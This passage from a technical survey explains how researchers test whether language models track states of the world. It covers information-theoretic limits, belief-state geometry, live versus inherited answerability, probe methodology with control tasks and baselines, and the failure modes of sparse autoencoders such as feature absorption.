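where Y is the next token, X the context, W the world state and E its group. The first term is the uncertainty that would remain even if the predictor knew the exact state of the world, for instance because people phrase things differently. The second term is the price of putting different states in one group. Dalla Riva proves that it equals an average Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far the states in each group differ in the next tokens they make likely. It is zero exactly when the encoding never groups two states that lead to different predictions in the contexts that training contains.

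Some distinctions do little to improve a model's predictions on average. Suppose a village is equally likely to have a railway station or not, and that this affects the text in only one context, where somebody has asked whether there is a station. The next token is "yes" with probability 0.9 if there is one and 0.1 if there isn't, and otherwise "no". A predictor that distinguishes the two states has 0.47 bits of uncertainty left in that context. One that merges them can do no better than give "yes" and "no" even odds, which leaves one bit, or 0.53 bits more. But if the context makes up 1% of the training text, merging adds only about 0.005 bits per token to the average, which is what training reduces.

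Dalla Riva adds a penalty of β for each bit of information in the encoding, so a distinction is worth keeping only if it improves prediction by more than the penalty. Separating two equally likely states takes one bit, so the distinction in the example survives only if β is below about 0.005. As β rises, the distinctions with the least predictive value per bit become unstable first. On this account, models should do worst on differences that rarely affect what people write, however important those differences are outside text. If no text could distinguish two states, merging them doesn't make prediction worse, and a larger corpus won't help the model tell them apart.

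Changing the training data can lead a model to track a distinction it would otherwise miss. In one of Dalla Riva's experiments, small models learned to predict code in Lisp, a programming language full of nested brackets. The experiment measured how much better they predicted correctly bracketed code than code with scrambled brackets. Models trained on code without brackets showed no useful difference (−0.002). The difference rose to 0.46 when a tenth of the training code kept its brackets, and to 0.78 when all of it did. None of the code was labelled as correct or incorrect.

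The theorem describes the lowest loss that an encoding allows. Dalla Riva doesn't claim that gradient descent, the training procedure that adjusts a model's weights in small steps, finds the best encoding. The penalty β is a stand-in for whatever bias toward simplicity real training has. Perhaps more importantly for tracking, he defines a model's encoding by which states of the world its outputs distinguish, so a model could reach the minimum loss without having a direction for stations, or any other arrangement of activations that a probe would find. The theorem also doesn't cover honesty or calibration. It gives a reason to expect that good predictors distinguish states of the world when the text depends on them, but researchers have to look inside models to find out how.

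### Belief states

There is a more exact theory of what to look for when a model must infer the situation from its prompt. Suppose a source repeatedly prints a 0, then a 1, then a random digit that is either 0 or 1, and an observer starts watching at an unknown point. If she sees 0 and then 1, she knows the random digit comes next, because a random 0 would have been followed by another 0. If she sees 1 and then 0, she can't tell whether the next digit is the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases she should give 0 and 1 even odds for the next digit. But in the first case she knows the digit after it will be 0, while in the second she should give 0 only a one-in-four chance.

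The observer's probabilities for where the source is in its cycle form her belief state. "Belief" is a technical term here, and it doesn't imply that the observer has a mind. When the source prints a token x, the new probability of each hidden state j is

η′<sub>j</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> η<sub>i</sub> T<sup>(x)</sup><sub>ij</sub> / Σ<sub>i,k</sub> η<sub>i</sub> T<sup>(x)</sup><sub>ik</sub>,

where η<sub>i</sub> is the old probability of state i, and T<sup>(x)</sup><sub>ij</sub> is the probability that a source in state i prints x and moves to state j. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one. With three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty, and the points that an ideal observer can reach form a pattern that researchers can calculate in advance.

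Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small models on the output of such sources and looked for the predicted patterns. For one source, the pattern was a fractal, with detail at every scale. A linear map from the model's 64-dimensional activations to the triangle reproduced it closely, and the pattern collapsed when the researchers shuffled which belief state went with which activation. Another source produced two random digits and then a third that depended on whether they matched. Many of its belief states lead to the same prediction for the next token. Distances between the model's activations matched distances between belief states closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) but matched distances between next-token predictions poorly (R² = 0.31). The model had kept distinctions that mattered only for later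 tokens, although it was trained on next-token prediction. The researchers found this arrangement only when they combined activations from all layers, so a search of the final layer alone would have missed it.

Models don't always track a hidden situation in full detail, even when they have the capacity. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five sources in parallel and combined their outputs into single tokens. An exact joint belief about all five would vary in 242 dimensions, but separate beliefs about each need only ten in total. The models used about ten when the sources were independent, in which case separate beliefs lose no information. When the sources depended slightly on one another, the models still began with separate beliefs, though these were less accurate, and added dimensions later in training.

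These models were small and trained only on the sources' output. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six general-purpose open models on 20,000-letter prompts from 40 such sources, 30 of them newly designed. In the last quarter of each prompt, linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the source and the model. Changing the activations also shifted the models' predictions in most settings. This is good evidence that the models tracked a situation given in the prompt, since they had to work out both how the source behaved and what state it was in.

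The high R² values are only partial evidence that the models track belief states, though. For some sources, activations from prompts with only short-range patterns also gave surprisingly high values, so part of the fit comes from something simpler than a full belief state. For others, the belief state and the next-token probabilities are equivalent, so a linear probe can't show which one a model represents. The best evidence comes from two families of sources where the activations recovered the belief states better than the true next-token probabilities could. The tracking was also better than the output suggested, since one model's predictions were typically about as good as those of a rule that uses only the last three to five letters, while its activations seemed to contain enough information to do better.

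Ordinary prose is a harder test because nobody knows its hidden states. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) therefore generated text with a known hidden state. He nudged a Gemma model along one of eight directions as it wrote each token, usually keeping the same direction and occasionally moving to a neighbouring one on a ring. He then trained a small model on the text. An ideal observer with full access to the Gemma model could identify the active direction 76% of the time. A probe on the small model identified it 58% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing, and recovered the ideal observer's belief state with an R² of 0.49. For a comparison model, trained on text in which the direction jumped anywhere on the ring, the R² was 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the success therefore came from recognising the traces each direction left in the text,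 and only a little from learning how one direction follows another.

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma 2 9B for similar patterns on ordinary web text, with no planted variable. Of 13 candidate groups of directions, five passed a test of whether a position among the corners predicts the next token better than any single direction does. Interventions supported only one of the five, which seems to concern grammatical person. Its predictive advantage held near the corners but disappeared between them, where a mixture of possibilities should matter most. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary, which seems right. *Beliefs in feedback (2026)* extends the theory to agents whose belief states depend on their own actions as well as on what they observe.

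### Inherited and live answerability

None of these experiments involves a world that changes outside the prompt. Reynolds asks what it would take for such changes to affect a model's output. He analyzes an "arrangement", which is the model together with any records, tools, sensors and human reviewers that can affect a particular task. He calls an output answerable to its target to the extent that a mismatch between them can affect what the arrangement produces, accepts or withdraws. This differs from the answerability of a speaker, who has to defend a claim or take it back, so even a thermometer can be answerable to the temperature.

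A frozen text-only model can have what he calls derivative answerability. Surveyors corrected maps and editors corrected encyclopedias, and those corrections shaped the text on which the model trained. This makes the model answerable to the facts only if people checked those facts when they made the corrections. Editors also correct propaganda heavily, but they check it against the party line. Post-training can strengthen derivative answerability, for example when developers reward a model for code that passes tests. But once training stops, a new mismatch between the model and the facts cannot change the weights.

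Live answerability requires a current route from the facts to the output. Retrieval, in which a program fetches documents and adds them to the prompt, provides a route through records. It should help with last week's election result if someone has updated the records, but not with a patient's current blood pressure if nobody has measured it. Tools can provide calculation or measurement if the model calls the right tool and uses the result. Images provide something like perception, though not calibrated measurement, and models that accept images still describe objects that aren't in them. In terms of the information limit, all of these add information about the world to T.

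Reynolds also argues that more information need not lead to correction. If an independent monitor raises an alert when a thermometer drifts, but everyone ignores the alert, the information about the error changes nothing. What he calls corrective control requires several connected steps. Information about the relevant change has to reach the system, the system has to detect the mismatch by a check that doesn't repeat the original error, and the result has to be specific enough to guide an improvement that someone or something then makes. Even a successful correction may not last. If a user corrects a chatbot and it revises its answer, the next conversation starts with the same weights and the same mistake, unless some memory outside the model carries the correction over.

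A system is more reliable the more often its outputs are right. It is answerable if its outputs would change if the facts were different, and it can have either property without the other. For example, a laboratory instrument and a text-only model might both correctly output "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". If the sample had contained a different amount, the instrument's output would have changed but the model's would not.

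It is unclear whether Reynolds's scheme predicts more than an inventory of the available information would. He proposes giving a medical system either retrieval or a measuring tool, then testing it on questions that depend on published guidelines and on questions about a particular patient. Retrieval should help mainly with the guideline questions, and the measuring tool with the patient questions. But he acknowledges that someone who considered only what information the system has would predict the same. A better test compares two checkers with the same information and the same accuracy, one of which tends to repeat the model's mistakes. If the other corrects more errors, then reliability depends on whether a checker's mistakes are independent of the model's, as well as on how much information is supplied.

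## Probes: decoding a world feature from activations

To test whether a language model's activations track a feature, researchers usually train a probe, a small model that predicts the feature from the activations. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method back to 2015, when researchers trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from vectors for single words. The method takes little compute and works for almost any feature that someone can label, but its results are easy to over-interpret because a probe's score depends on the probe and the test data as well as on the language model.

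### Training and testing a probe

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, investigated whether Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta, tracks latitude. Their procedure is typical. They collected the names and coordinates of 39,585 places around the world, ran each name through the model, and saved the activation for the name's last token at every layer. The choice of token matters because Llama-2 processes text from left to right, so its activation for "Los" can't depend on "Angeles".

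In the smallest Llama-2 model, each activation is a list of 4,096 numbers. For an activation a, a linear probe predicts the latitude w · a + b, where w is a list of 4,096 weights and b is a constant. Training chooses w and b to minimise

Σ<sub>i</sub> (y<sub>i</sub> − w · a<sub>i</sub> − b)<sup>2</sup> + λ‖w‖<sup>2</sup>,

where y<sub>i</sub> is the true latitude of place i. The last term penalises large weights, which discourages the probe from fitting accidents of the training data, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Another set of weights predicts longitude. The language model's own weights stay fixed throughout.

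The researchers then test the probe on places they left out of its training. The usual measure is

R<sup>2</sup> = 1 − Σ<sub>i</sub> (y<sub>i</sub> − ŷ<sub>i</sub>)<sup>2</sup> / Σ<sub>i</sub> (y<sub>i</sub> − ȳ)<sup>2</sup>,

where ŷ<sub>i</sub> is the prediction and ȳ the average latitude. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. A probe that does worse than the average has a negative score.

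The same method works for other quantities. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) applies it to economic statistics. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) trains a probe to predict the base-2 logarithm of a number, so an error of 1 means the probe was off by a factor of two.

If the feature is a category, such as a word's part of speech, the probe is a classifier. It computes one score per category and converts the scores into probabilities:

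P(k | a) = exp(w<sub>k</sub> · a + b<sub>k</sub>) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(w<sub>j</sub> · a + b<sub>j</sub>).

Training a probe raises the probability it assigns to the correct category. A nonlinear probe puts a small neural network between the activation and the prediction, so it can find more complicated patterns than a linear probe can, but it can also compute more of the feature itself instead of decoding it from the activation.

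### When the probe learns the task itself

A probe with thousands of weights can memorise the parts of speech of many words in its training data. If "table" is labelled a noun there, the probe can label it a noun in the test data just by recognising the word. It can do that from any activation that preserves the word's identity, even if the model hasn't sorted words into parts of speech.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how well a probe can memorise. In their control task, each word gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears, so "table" might always be tagged as a verb. Because the tags are random, a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

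For example, suppose a test text has 1,000 words, 950 of which also occurred in training, and there are ten equally common tags. On the control task, a probe that had memorised the tag of every training word would get those 950 right and guess about 5 of the other 50 correctly, for an accuracy of 95.5%. If it scored 97% on the real parts of speech, its selectivity would be only 1.5 points, so the 97% would be weak evidence about the model. A probe that scored 96% on the real task and 60% on the control task would be much better evidence despite its lower accuracy, because its selectivity would be 36 points.

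Hewitt and Liang found a similar contrast in ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and a nonlinear one 97.3%. But the linear probe got only 71.2% of the random tags right, compared with 92.8% for the nonlinear one, so its selectivity was 26.0 and the nonlinear probe's was 4.5. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

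Control tasks still overturn some probing results. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studies vectors that, when added to a model's activations, make it perform a task such as naming an object's colour. A nonlinear probe seemed to recover the colours in all six models, with top-ten accuracies of 82% to 88%. But it did at least as well on the control task in every model, scoring 88% to 99%, so the researchers counted all six results as failures.

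Selectivity is also an imperfect measure, because control accuracy partly depends on how easy it is to tell from an activation which word the model is processing, which is a property of the model. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection after a method that had looked especially selective on another test predicted 74% of random tags correctly. Belinkov adds that it is less clear how to build control tasks for properties of whole sentences.

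For numerical features, researchers can compare a probe's error with that of a probe trained on shuffled labels. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) did this with city coordinates in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*. If the average error is 1,000 km with real coordinates and 4,000 km with shuffled ones, for example, the probe has removed 75% of the error. If no city appears in both training and test data, the comparison mainly shows that the probe beats chance, because memorising the training cities doesn't help with the test cities.

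### Wording and untrained networks

A probe can also succeed because the label follows from the wording of the input. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) measures this with a "floor", the score of a predictor that has no access to the model and uses only simple features of the text, such as which short runs of letters it contains.

Garg applied this to probes from 2024 that predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of a Llama-2 chatbot. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time, but the floors were 92% to 98%. Language models had written the test conversations while playing users with particular attributes, and had evidently made the attributes easy to detect. The chatbot may still represent its users' attributes, but these accuracies can't show whether it does.

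Removing the words that name a feature can leave other words that predict it. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested static word vectors, which are lists of numbers that summarise which other words a word tends to occur with. Each word has the same vector in every context. He averaged the vectors of the words in each of 188 short stories, which a language model had written under instructions never to name the emotion conveyed. A simple classifier on these averages picked the right emotion out of twelve for 41% to 51% of the stories, compared with 8% for uniform guessing. Stories about grief share vocabulary even if the word "grief" never appears.

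Another baseline is a network with the same architecture but random weights. Such a network has learned nothing about the world, but its activations still depend on which words it receives, and a probe can use that. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes probes trained to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activations of BERT, a widely used model from 2018. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but their results were not statistically distinguishable at any layer from those of probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies of BERT. When the probes were trained to identify parts of speech instead, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the random copies.

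### Usable information beyond a baseline

Subtracting a baseline's score from the probe's can be misleading. Suppose a word's identity settles its part of speech in 95% of cases, and a model's activations encode the part of speech only in the other 5%. A probe on the activations would do much worse than the baseline, a probe on word identity, so the difference would be negative even though the activations contain exactly the information the baseline lacks.

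Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, train one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and the activation together. The difference between the two probes' scores measures what the activation adds to the baseline.

Mutual information is a poor measure of this, because it ignores how hard a feature is to extract. An encrypted document has as much mutual information with its topic as the readable version, but the readable version is obviously more useful. Hewitt and colleagues therefore use a measure that depends on the permitted family of probes, V. The uncertainty that remains about a label Y, given an activation R, is

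H<sub>V</sub>(Y | R) = min<sub>f in V</sub> E[−log f<sub>R</sub>(Y)],

where f<sub>R</sub>(Y) is the probability that probe f gives to the correct label. This is the average loss of the best probe in the family. (Strictly, the minimum may be a limit that no single probe reaches.) The usable information in R is H<sub>V</sub>(Y) − H<sub>V</sub>(Y | R), and what R adds to a baseline B is

H<sub>V</sub>(Y | B) − H<sub>V</sub>(Y | B, R).

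Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase as a model processes its input, because processing can make a feature easier to extract. If V contains every possible function, the two measures are equal.

Conditioning on a baseline can give different results from subtracting it. Subtraction gave 0.20 bits of usable information about broad parts of speech beyond word identity for ELMo's first layer and 0.16 for its second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so much of the apparent decline between the layers was a loss of information that the word itself already supplied.

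### Features that coincide

A test set can also contain another feature that correlates with the target feature. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predicted whether a model could recover from a failure when given an activation from a written chain of reasoning. Activations from early in the chain worked more often, so a probe might have been detecting only position. To check this, the researchers trained control probes after shuffling the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes ranked activations better than their controls, by an average of 28 percentage points in one model and 26 in the other.

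This remedy requires researchers to know which other feature the probe might be using. For latitude, Gurnee and Tegmark worried that it might be country. Suppose a model has a direction for "is in France", another for "is in Australia", and so on, but nothing that relates the countries to one another. A probe could put a weight of 46 on the French direction and −25 on the Australian one, and it would place every town in mainland France within about five degrees of its true latitude, including towns it hadn't seen before. But the probe would have learned the countries' latitudes from its labels, and the model would be tracking only which country each town is in.

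A random split into training and test places can't detect this, because both sets contain French towns. If researchers leave every French place out of training, the probe can't learn a weight for the French direction. It can then place French towns correctly only if the activations relate France to other countries in a way that the probe can learn from those countries. Holding out whole categories is therefore a much harder test than holding out individual items.

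### Space and time in Llama-2

Probes for geography are older than large language models. In 2021, Liétard and colleagues concluded that the models of the time had learned only limited geographic information, but their largest model had 345 million weights. Two years later, Gurnee and Tegmark tested models with up to 70 billion, on six datasets:

| Dataset | Names | R², 7B model | R², 70B model | Error, 70B model | Error with category held out |
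|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

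The R² figures come from a layer 60% of the way through each model. Scores rose through roughly the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones, which the researchers took as strong evidence that the information is linearly decodable.

The error in the last two columns is based on rank. For Lyon, it is the share of names whose predicted positions are closer to Lyon's true position than the probe's prediction for Lyon is. Random predictions would score 0.5. The held-out categories were countries, US states, New York boroughs, centuries, decades and years.

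The error for dates barely changed in this test. For countries it more than doubled but stayed well below 0.5, and for boroughs it rose close to chance level. Gurnee and Tegmark report that the probes tended to put held-out countries in the right direction relative to other places, but not in the right absolute position. They considered this only weak evidence that the model has its own map, because the model could instead have a hierarchy of regions that cross national borders.

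They also checked whether the probes depended on the type of place, for example by leaving one kind of entity out of training and then testing on it. The error for world places rose only from 0.113 to 0.147, so the model seems to encode the locations of cities and natural features in similar ways. The exception was art and entertainment, where the error rose from 0.159 to 0.271.

Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models had learned more than superficial statistics. But their controls didn't include static word vectors for the same names, which would have shown how much of the map can be recovered from such statistics alone.

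### What word statistics already contain

Barenholtz ran that comparison on the world places and historical figures. His probes on the 7B model reproduced the published results, with an R² of 0.87 for coordinates and 0.78 for year of death. Averages of static word vectors reached 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. The vectors contain indirect clues to location. For example, the names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "learnt", and those of western places are closer to the names of American universities.

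Some of Llama-2's remaining advantage comes from working out which place or person a name refers to. Barenholtz supplied this information by using static vectors for Wikipedia articles, so that two places with the same name have different vectors. These vectors reached 0.79 for both coordinates, compared with 0.89 and 0.90 for Llama-2 on the same places, and did about as well as Llama-2 on year of death. Their median location error was 2,448 km, compared with 758 km for Llama-2. The comparison slightly favours the static vectors because they come from Wikipedia, the source of many of the names.

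R² hides this difference in precision because most of the variation in latitude and longitude lies between countries. A predictor that is given only a place's country, and always outputs that country's average coordinates, scores 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. These scores are higher than those of any of the Llama-2 probes, so a probe could score 0.9 even if the model tracked only countries.

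Within countries, the probe's predictions correlated with true latitude at only 0.35 and with longitude at 0.23. But when Barenholtz removed the part of Llama-2's activations that could be linearly predicted from the country, and trained a new probe on the rest, the correlations rose to 0.55 and 0.53. The activations evidently contain information about positions within countries that the original probe made little use of, perhaps because errors between countries affect R² much more. This is evidence against the simplest version of the country hypothesis.

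Holding out larger regions gave worse results. When Barenholtz left out one continent at a time, R² fell below zero for both coordinates, for Llama-2 and for every other set of vectors he tested. It is hard to say how much this shows, because a linear probe trained without American places has to extrapolate far beyond the longitudes in its training data and could fail even if the model had a good but curved map. When he left out whole periods of history, Llama-2 still reached an R² of 0.19, while all the static vectors he tested fell below zero, so its advantage there doesn't come only from sorting people into familiar periods.

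Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why word statistics contain so much geography and history. They assume that how often two words i and j occur together depends on how far apart the things they name are:

P<sub>ij</sub> = P<sub>i</sub> P<sub>j</sub> C(d<sub>ij</sub>),

where P<sub>i</sub> and P<sub>j</sub> are the words' own frequencies, d<sub>ij</sub> is the distance in space or time, and C is some function of it. They prove that word vectors trained on such statistics vary in waves along the underlying dimension. A linear probe can add up these waves to approximate a coordinate, and it gets more precise as it uses shorter ones. The researchers found the predicted shapes both in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in large language models. The circle of calendar months even survived when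 they removed every sentence that mentioned two months together, because many other words also vary with the season.

The comparison undermines the inference from a high probe score to a model of the world that goes beyond word associations. It doesn't show that Llama-2 fails to track location. Static word vectors also track location, though less precisely, because what people write depends on where things are.

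Spelling alone goes surprisingly far as well. Garg's floor for the world places, from runs of two to four letters, was 0.61. He expresses a probe's score as a share of the distance between the floor and a ceiling, which he sets to 1 here. For the 7B model this is

(0.881 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) ≈ 0.7,

so the activations contain a good deal that the spelling doesn't. For New York City the floor was 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.37. The 70B model's 0.36 lies inside that interval, and the 7B model's 0.22 lies below it. Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that larger models might eventually form detailed maps of cities, but borough names and street numbers could explain these scores.

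Newer models have had trouble at this scale too. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three open models coordinates in Los Angeles and London and compared the descriptions they wrote with Airbnb listings. Before further training, GPT-OSS and Qwen3.5 scored worse than descriptions picked at random from other listings, and Gemma 4 scored only slightly better. Style may explain part of this, since the random descriptions were already written as listings. After training on listings from some areas, the models recalled those areas best when given coordinates as text, but described unfamiliar areas better when given a continuous encoding of the location, so performance on familiar areas was a poor guide to performance on new ones.

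### What a successful or failed probe supports

Suppose a latitude probe is selective, beats baselines built from spelling and word vectors, and works on countries left out of its training. We can then conclude that, for names of this kind, the activations at that layer carry information about latitude beyond those baselines, and that the probe can extract it with a known error. The activations would then track latitude reliably across names. This would be a substantial finding, and few published probes have passed all of these tests.

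A probe's success still wouldn't show that the model uses the information, which only an intervention could establish. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. A probe could still tell past from present tense in one network's activations 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% after ordinary training. Much of the information came from the word vectors the networks started with.

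A failed probe is even harder to interpret. The researchers may have probed the wrong token. Gurnee and Tegmark's scores for headlines improved notably when they used a full stop after the headline instead of its last word. Researchers may also have chosen the wrong labels. In Garg's tests of Othello-GPT, a linear probe was right 74% of the time when the labels were "black", "white" and "empty", but 99% when they were "mine", "theirs" and "empty". Chance in training also matters. *DIRECTPROBE* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) found that the accuracy of the same classifier varied by up to about 8% between training runs.

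The information may also be present in a form that the probe can't extract. Suppose two numbers in an activation are each +1 or −1 at random, and a feature is present exactly when they match. A linear regression on the two numbers would have an R² of zero, but a probe that multiplied them would always be right. Real models show signs of nonlinear encoding. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) reports that longitude appears to be nonlinear in the final-layer vectors it examines, and *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) introduces a probe for curved functions of time and place. But *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) points out that a sufficiently flexible probe can produce the result by itself, so allowing any nonlinear probe doesn't solve the problem.

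Sometimes a probe's score falls because the inputs have become less informative, even though the representation is no worse. Garg trained small models to combine the results of several scientific studies, then tested them on data with noisier studies. The R² of a probe for one intermediate quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40, while the best score possible from the inputs fell from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe therefore recovered about the same share of what was available as before.

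*Steerable but Not Decodable* provides the clearest evidence that probes can miss something. It tests whether several increasingly flexible methods can decode a task's answers from the vectors that steer the models, across 72 combinations of model and task. In five combinations, every method failed, although adding the vector still changed what the model wrote.

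## Learned features: finding tracked variables without labels

A probe can find only what its labels describe, so a poor choice of labels, such as colours for Othello-GPT, can hide what a model tracks. Sparse autoencoders use no labels. They find directions that recur in a model's activations, and researchers then try to work out what each direction responds to.

### Rebuilding an activation from a few directions

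A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on a language model's activations, usually from a single layer. It learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a small number of them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used dictionaries of 73,728 directions for Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 numbers. Each approximation used 80 to 320 directions, depending on the setting.

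The encoder computes how strongly each direction is present in an activation a:

z = f(W<sub>enc</sub> a + b<sub>enc</sub>).

In the original design, f replaces negative entries with zero, so each entry of z is the score of a linear probe with everything below zero cut off. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the m directions d<sub>1</sub>, …, d<sub>m</sub>:

â = z<sub>1</sub>d<sub>1</sub> + … + z<sub>m</sub>d<sub>m</sub> + b<sub>dec</sub>.

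Training minimises the average of

‖a − â‖<sup>2</sup> + λ(z<sub>1</sub> + … + z<sub>m</sub>).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A learned feature is one entry in the dictionary, and it is active when its z is above zero.

The penalty leads training to favour directions that many activations share. Reconstruction alone wouldn't favour any particular directions, since any 2,304 independent ones can rebuild every activation perfectly. Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and many activations equal (0.6, 0.8). A dictionary containing just (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuilds these with strengths of 0.6 and 0.8, for a penalty of 1.4λ. If the dictionary also contains the direction (0.6, 0.8), one entry at strength 1 is enough, and the penalty falls to λ. Directions usually have a fixed length of 1, because longer directions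 would otherwise reduce the penalty by allowing smaller strengths.

Whether the model itself uses these directions depends on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that models represent more properties than they have dimensions by giving each property a direction, with only a few present at a time. Newer designs keep the dictionary but enforce sparsity differently. For example, TopK autoencoders keep only the k strongest entries and set the rest to zero.

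The encoder is part of the autoencoder, not the language model. If a learned feature tracks something, the activations contain information about it in a form that a simple readout can extract. Baker and colleagues call this a usable format and distinguish it from actual use.

### Testing a label

Researchers usually begin interpreting a feature by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly. In 2024, Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet whose strongest examples were about the Golden Gate Bridge. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes two tests that this feature passed. It was sensitive to the bridge, activating on indirect descriptions, mentions in different languages and images. It was also specific, activating most strongly only when the bridge was present, though it could be weakly active for similar bridges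 and other San Francisco landmarks.

That last qualification can matter a lot. Suppose a test text contains 800 passages about the bridge. A feature is active on 1,000 passages, and 600 of these are about the bridge, including the 100 on which it is most active. Someone who reads only those 100 will find no errors, but the label "Golden Gate Bridge" is wrong for 400 of the 1,000. Counting the feature as active only at the strengths found in the top 100 removes the false alarms, but it lowers the hit rate, the share of bridge passages that the feature catches, from 75% to 12.5%. Reading further down the list of examples would not reveal the 200 bridge passages on which the feature is inactive, because the list contains only passages on which it is active.

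A proper test therefore starts from new passages with and without the property, chosen independently of the feature, and measures hits and false alarms at several activation strengths. Automatic scoring is usually less demanding. In Korznikov and colleagues' version, a language model reads up to 15 of the passages that activate the feature most strongly and writes a label. Another model is given the label and 100 passages, and is scored on how accurately it predicts which ones activate the feature. Half of these passages activate it at various strengths, and the other half are drawn at random from those that don't.

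This test can detect false alarms, because it includes weakly active passages, but it's poor at detecting misses. Suppose one passage in 1,000 contains a harmful request, and a feature for harmful requests stays inactive on half of those passages. The 50 inactive passages would then include a missed request in only about one test in 40.

A feature's label can also be wrong even when the feature scores highly on one dataset. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature in Gemma 2 9B that correctly distinguished ChatGPT's writing from people's in 82% of pairs. The feature responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation, and the ChatGPT texts in the dataset were more likely to end in a full stop. Another feature ranked sentences containing "living room" above others in 99% of pairs, but in only 64% after the researchers translated the sentences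 into French. It was active on the English phrase and not at all on the French one. Its automatic label, "Mentions of living rooms", would be accurate only with "in English" added.

### Features that split or miss cases

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured misses directly in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated a feature, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages activated the feature. Of 1,347 features in Gemma 2 2B with automatic scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

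People who didn't know where a passage came from rated 79% of the failures indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of passages that really were examples, so the new passages didn't cause the failures. About 6% of the features with good labels therefore missed at least half of the cases they should have caught. The true share may be higher, because the researchers excluded nearly 80% of the features they sampled, and the remaining ones are probably simpler than average. The excluded features were too rare to test or weren't reliably active on shortened versions of their own examples. Larger dictionaries had lower hit rates on average.

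*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) explains some of these misses. One feature in Gemma 2 2B seemed to detect words that start with "s", but it was inactive on "short", where the dictionary's entry for that specific word was active instead. The penalty on activity causes this. Suppose the activation for "short" is u + v, where u is the direction for "starts with S", v is the direction for "short", and the two are at right angles. Separate entries for u and v would each have strength 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. A single entry with the direction (u + v)/√2 rebuilds the same activation at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The autoencoder can therefore reduce its loss by including some of "starts with S" in the entry for "short" and leaving the general entry inactive.

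Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, and they found it in every autoencoder they tested on a language model, including hundreds that other researchers had published. In a small simulation with four known features, an autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only alongside another.

A property can also split between entries. One dictionary had separate features for words starting with "l" and with "L", so testing only the first would miss every word with a capital. Splitting is easy to fix once someone notices it, but absorption is harder because the missing cases can be scattered over many specific entries. Both problems are in the dictionary, not the model. The activation for "short" still contains the information that the word starts with "s", and an ordinary linear probe can find it. No single learned feature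 matched the probes' average performance on first letters.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the length of a line

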